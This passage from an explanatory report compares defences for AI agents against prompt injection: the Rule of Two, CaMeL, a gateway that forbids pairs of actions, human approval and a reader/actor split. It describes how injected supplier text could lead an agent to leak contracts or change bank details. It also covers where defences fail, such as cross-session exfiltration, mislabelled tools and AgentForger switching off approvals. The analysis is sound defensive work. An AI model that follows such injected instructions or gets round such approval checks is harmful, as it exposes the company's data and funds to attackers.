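The delay is probably minor. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a check involving the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each value may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, 100 calls would take ten seconds longer. Writing the policies is a far greater burden, and a mistaken rule can block real work or allow an attack.

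Even a correct rule can miss an attack if it checks each call separately. The procurement agent may need to read contracts and email suppliers, so a checker that allows both calls could let the agent send a contract to a stranger.

### No more than two of three

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, turns Willison's three conditions for data theft into a rule for designing agents. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of the following:

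- exposure to untrusted content
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work unsupervised, and a person may have to approve its actions. Meta's last item is broader than Willison's, which covers only ways to send data out, so Meta's version also applies to an agent that replaces a supplier's bank details.

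A company could apply the rule to the procurement agent by having employees type in the invoice details, so that the agent never reads a supplier's words. Or it could let the agent read everything but not change or send anything, and have employees act on its reports. Either choice would make the agent much less useful.

An agent can also lose a permission partway through a session. Surapani and colleagues suggest that once an agent has read untrusted content, any later action that changes something should need fresh authorisation, even if the agent already has the tool for it. This restricts the agent less than removing the tool, but an agent that starts every task by reading its mail would need that authorisation almost every time.

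The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with only two of the three can still cause harm. An agent with no private data can still delete public records or send abusive messages if a stranger's text misleads it. Untrusted text can also pass between sessions. If one session reads an email and saves a note, a later session may read that note without access to the mailbox, so the company has to treat the note as untrusted too. And if both sessions use the same credential, anyone who steals it gets the permissions of both.

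### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design that Google researchers and their colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent handle untrusted text without the text determining what the agent does. Suppose an employee asks for a supplier's latest invoice to be paid if it matches the order. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount, compare it with the order and pay if they match. Another model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.

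A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the company's policy before a tool uses that value. As Surapani and colleagues explain, untrusted content can't change the program's steps even if it misleads the model that reads it. An instruction in the invoice to send out a contract has no effect, because the program has no step that sends contracts.

An attacker can still put a false amount in the invoice. If the program next sends a document to whatever address the email gives, the attacker can supply that address too. Tracking the source of each value allows a policy to forbid sending private documents to an address that came from an email.

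This design suits tasks whose steps are largely determined by the user's request, and is much less suited to requests such as "deal with whatever this supplier needs", because nobody can plan the work without reading the supplier's message. CaMeL also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen credential outside the interpreter.

### Forbidding combinations of actions

In *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga proposes a gateway that records what an agent has already done. The company gives each tool an action type, such as reading, writing, deleting or sending outside, and lists the pairs of types that may not occur in the same session. If one of those pairs is reading confidential data and sending outside, an agent that has read a contract can't email a supplier in the same session. The gateway can also block longer sequences, such as reading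 a secret, writing it to another file and then sending that file to a colleague.

The same gateway checks whether an action fits the task the user declared at the start. When an agent hands work to another agent, the gateway gives the second agent no more authority than the first had.

Muruaga proves that the gateway prevents every harmful outcome that requires a forbidden pair. The reasoning is short. Whichever of the two actions comes second, the gateway has already recorded the first and refuses. But the proof makes several assumptions:

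- The list includes a necessary pair for every outcome the company wants to prevent.
- The gateway considers one call at a time, so two agents can't each complete half of a pair at the same moment.
- The list doesn't change during the session.
- The attacker can't compromise the gateway itself.

A company may also exempt a pair of actions before a session starts if the task needs both, but the proof doesn't cover exempted pairs. A procurement agent that has to send suppliers their own contracts would need such an exemption, so it would lose protection for one of its most sensitive tasks.

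The evaluation has 3,154 test instances, of which 949 measure usefulness. For AgentDojo's security tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the model had fully followed the attacker's instructions. The tests on two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, only checked whether the gateway's rules would stop the attacker's tool, without running a model.

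| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the test | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive (200 tools) | 100% | 0% |
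| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy (200 tools) | 100% | 30% |

The gateway stopped all the data theft in AgentDojo's four domains and in InjecAgent. It was much weaker against direct harm, because a single permitted action can cause it, leaving no combination of actions to forbid. In AgentDojo, 12 of the 18 successful attacks created a calendar event during a task that allowed the agent to write.

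In Agent Security Bench, tools for exfiltrating and exporting data got through. The test's classifier had labelled both types as writing, because it relied on the benchmark's attack categories instead of what the tools did, so the rule against reading data and sending it outside never applied. Muruaga points out that the existing rule would have stopped both if they had been labelled correctly. That is a fair defence of the method, but a company using it would also have to label its tools, and could make the same mistake with a harmless-sounding export function.

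An incomplete list can be just as damaging. When Muruaga removed one pair from the rules for InjecAgent, the rate of successful data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. The zeros in the table come from rules written for benchmarks whose attacks were already public, so they are closer to a best case than to a forecast. All the tests were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the adaptive attacks personally. An attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another also gets through, because the gateway starts a new record for each session.

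The agent's task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points across the 949 usefulness tests. The rate did not fall for travel tasks, but it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% for banking tasks, a loss of about one in seven of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Progent, a rival system with hand-written rules for individual tools, also allowed no successful attacks in a matched comparison and kept about the same usefulness, so forbidding combinations is not the only way to get this result on these tests.

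### Asking a person first

Muruaga measured the 8.6-point loss with a simulated person available to approve actions that the gateway blocks without approval. When nobody could approve them, the loss rose to 13.9 points. Neither number includes the time a real person would spend or the mistakes they would make.

Goel rates human approval high for security but low for autonomy, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop examining the requests they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved more than nine in ten of the requests they saw, but this doesn't prove that they approved without reading. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

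The finding does show that people get a lot of practice at approving requests. Experienced users also switched approvals off more often than new users did, which suggests that many thought the prompts weren't worth the interruption. To measure careless approval directly, a company could insert test requests that any attentive reviewer should refuse and count how many are approved. Without such a test, the approval rate is weak evidence of how well people would catch an attack.

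The number of requests matters because a reviewer's attention is limited. At ten seconds per request, an agent that asks 200 times a day takes up more than half an hour of the reviewer's time. If the agent asked only five times a day, the reviewer could spend five minutes on each request and still use less time in total.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt repeats the confused deputy problem with a person as the deputy, because reviewers can't see whose request they are authorizing. They recommend showing the recipient, the data involved and the outside content that influenced the request. They would also let the reviewer narrow or edit the action, not just accept or refuse it. In their example, software applies fixed rules and blocks the action, and then a person decides whether to make an exception.

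The Australian Signals Directorate adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. AgentForger shows why, since the attacker's instructions led the builder to switch off approvals for the agent it was making. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. This takes less human effort than asking a person, but the same malicious text may deceive all the agents if they use the same model.

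Human approval works best when an injected instruction has a visible effect, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account. It doesn't stop the false Postmark tool, because the approval screen would show a correct email. A thief with a stolen credential can bypass that screen unless the bank or mail service also requires approval.

### The procurement agent in two parts

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing work between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The procurement agent would become two agents, one that reads suppliers' messages and another that acts.

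The reader sees supplier emails and web pages, but it has no private data, can't send data outside the system, and can't change anything. Because a web address can carry data out, an ordinary program fetches the pages from a fixed list, and the reader can't choose others. The reader also keeps no memory between messages, so one supplier's email can't affect how it reads a competitor's quotation.

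The reader can output only a form with fixed fields: a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number, an amount, a date and a request type chosen from a short list. An ordinary program rejects anything that doesn't fit. The actor receives the completed form and can read the contracts, bank details and purchase ledger, change contracts, approve payments and send email. It no longer browses the web, because any page it opened would be untrusted content.

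| Agent | Untrusted inputs | Private stores | Outward channels | Changes | Direct paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 16 |
| Reader | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

All 16 direct paths close, because neither agent both reads text from outsiders and has access worth misusing. This holds only while the form has no free-text field. If the company adds a "comments" field, the actor again has one untrusted input, which opens 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 leak paths and allows 1 × 2 = 2 harmful changes.

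The contract store could reopen paths in the same way. It is counted as private data, but suppliers often draft the contracts, so one could contain a hidden instruction. It is safest for the actor to receive prices, dates and other terms as fixed fields too, and never the full document.

A correctly formatted form can still contain false values. An injected instruction could make the reader enter $48,000 instead of $4,800, give the wrong supplier number, or classify a complaint as an invoice. The company can catch many such errors by comparing the form with its own records. It should send payments only to the account on file and replies only to the address on file, and have an employee phone the supplier before changing either.

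Some false values will pass. If the company automatically pays any invoice within 2% of the order, and its orders total $5 million a year, suppliers could overcharge by up to $100,000 a year without triggering a review. But a dishonest supplier could do this by writing the higher amount on the invoice, without hiding any instructions in it. The remaining risk is largely ordinary invoice fraud, which companies already have ways to detect.

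Splitting the agent doesn't protect the actor's credentials, which still give access to everything the actor uses. Someone who steals them can bypass the form, and a tampered payment tool would still receive whatever the actor sends it. The company therefore also needs short-lived tokens and a check at the payment system that rejects payments involving new accounts or unusually large amounts, no matter who makes the request.

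The main drawback is that some suppliers' messages don't fit on a form, such as an offer to deliver half an order now and half in March in return for a waived fee, and an employee would have to handle those. If 1,000 messages arrive each month and each takes an employee five minutes, handling them all takes about 83 hours. If a fifth don't fit the form, employees still spend about 17 hours on them, so the company keeps about 80% of the saving it would get from an agent that handled everything.

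### Small permissions that add up

An agent can also combine permissions to learn or do more than any one of them seems to allow. Suppose a payroll tool won't reveal anyone's salary but will give the total for any group of at least five people. An agent asks for the total for six people and gets $420,000, then leaves one person out and gets $350,000. Both requests were allowed, but together they reveal that the person left out earns $70,000.

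Database researchers have studied this kind of inference for decades. Their remedies include auditing the questions and adding random noise to the answers, but Surapani and colleagues think these don't transfer directly to agents. An agent can combine emails, calendars and contracts, which have no common format, and draw a conclusion that appears in none of them. The procurement actor might infer from a contract's end date and a fall in orders that the company plans to drop a supplier. A reply that avoids discussing next year could reveal this plan without copying a word from either source.

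In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues list seven requirements for authorising agents, and find that limiting how much information an agent accumulates is the least satisfied. Of the ten families of security mechanism they compared, none fully meets this requirement and two partly meet it. One tracks how information moves between tools, and the other records where it came from. Neither can calculate how much an agent may learn in total before it exceeds what its task requires. The review covers 89 sources, but an unpublished system might do better.

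*Bounded Agents* addresses part of the problem by letting a company forbid dangerous pairs of actions. Checking every combination by hand would be a lot of work, since an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Muruaga avoids this by starting from the outcomes to prevent, and needed only three to nine forbidden pairs for each set of tests. But this works only for outcomes someone has thought of, and an inference drawn from several permitted documents may involve no forbidden action.

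Permissions also accumulate, as a company approves a calendar connector one month and a payment tool the next. Surapani and colleagues recommend reviewing an agent's permissions again whenever a tool is added or its function changes. The reviewer would then at least see the combined permissions, though there is no general method for deciding whether they are excessive.

### Should companies keep agents to low-risk tasks?

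The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this rules out the procurement agent in either form, since it handles payments and confidential contracts. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop the process.

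Following that advice makes an agent less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from its access. An agent that can read an invoice but can't see the order or make the payment leaves most of the work to an employee. There are no reliable figures for how much companies gain from wide access, so the table uses invented ones. In the table, every version of the agent has the same chance of being taken over.

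| Version | Saving per year | Loss if taken over | Net gain at 1% chance per year | Net gain at 10% chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts mail and drafts replies | $30,000 | $5,000 | $29,950 | $29,500 |
| Reader and actor | $60,000 | $50,000 | $59,500 | $55,000 |
| One agent with full access | $80,000 | $600,000 | $74,000 | $20,000 |

With these numbers, full access is better than the split design only if the chance of a takeover is below about 3.6% a year. If the worst loss were $10 million, that threshold would drop to about 0.2%. Few companies could estimate the risk of an attack on their own agent that precisely, which is a good reason to avoid full access when a mistake could be ruinous.

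The example also shows that a company could lose out by following the advice too strictly. The split version gains far more than the low-risk one at either level of risk, because it keeps most of the saving and removes most of the possible loss. The size of that advantage depends on the invented figures, but a company can often reduce a task's risk by changing how an agent does it rather than giving up the task.

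The agencies' recommendations still allow agents to do important work. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls for temporary credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones. It also advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and increase access in stages, putting reversibility ahead of efficiency while security practices mature. The procurement agent, for example, could match invoices for several months before it approves small payments to existing suppliers, while employees continue to handle changes to bank details.
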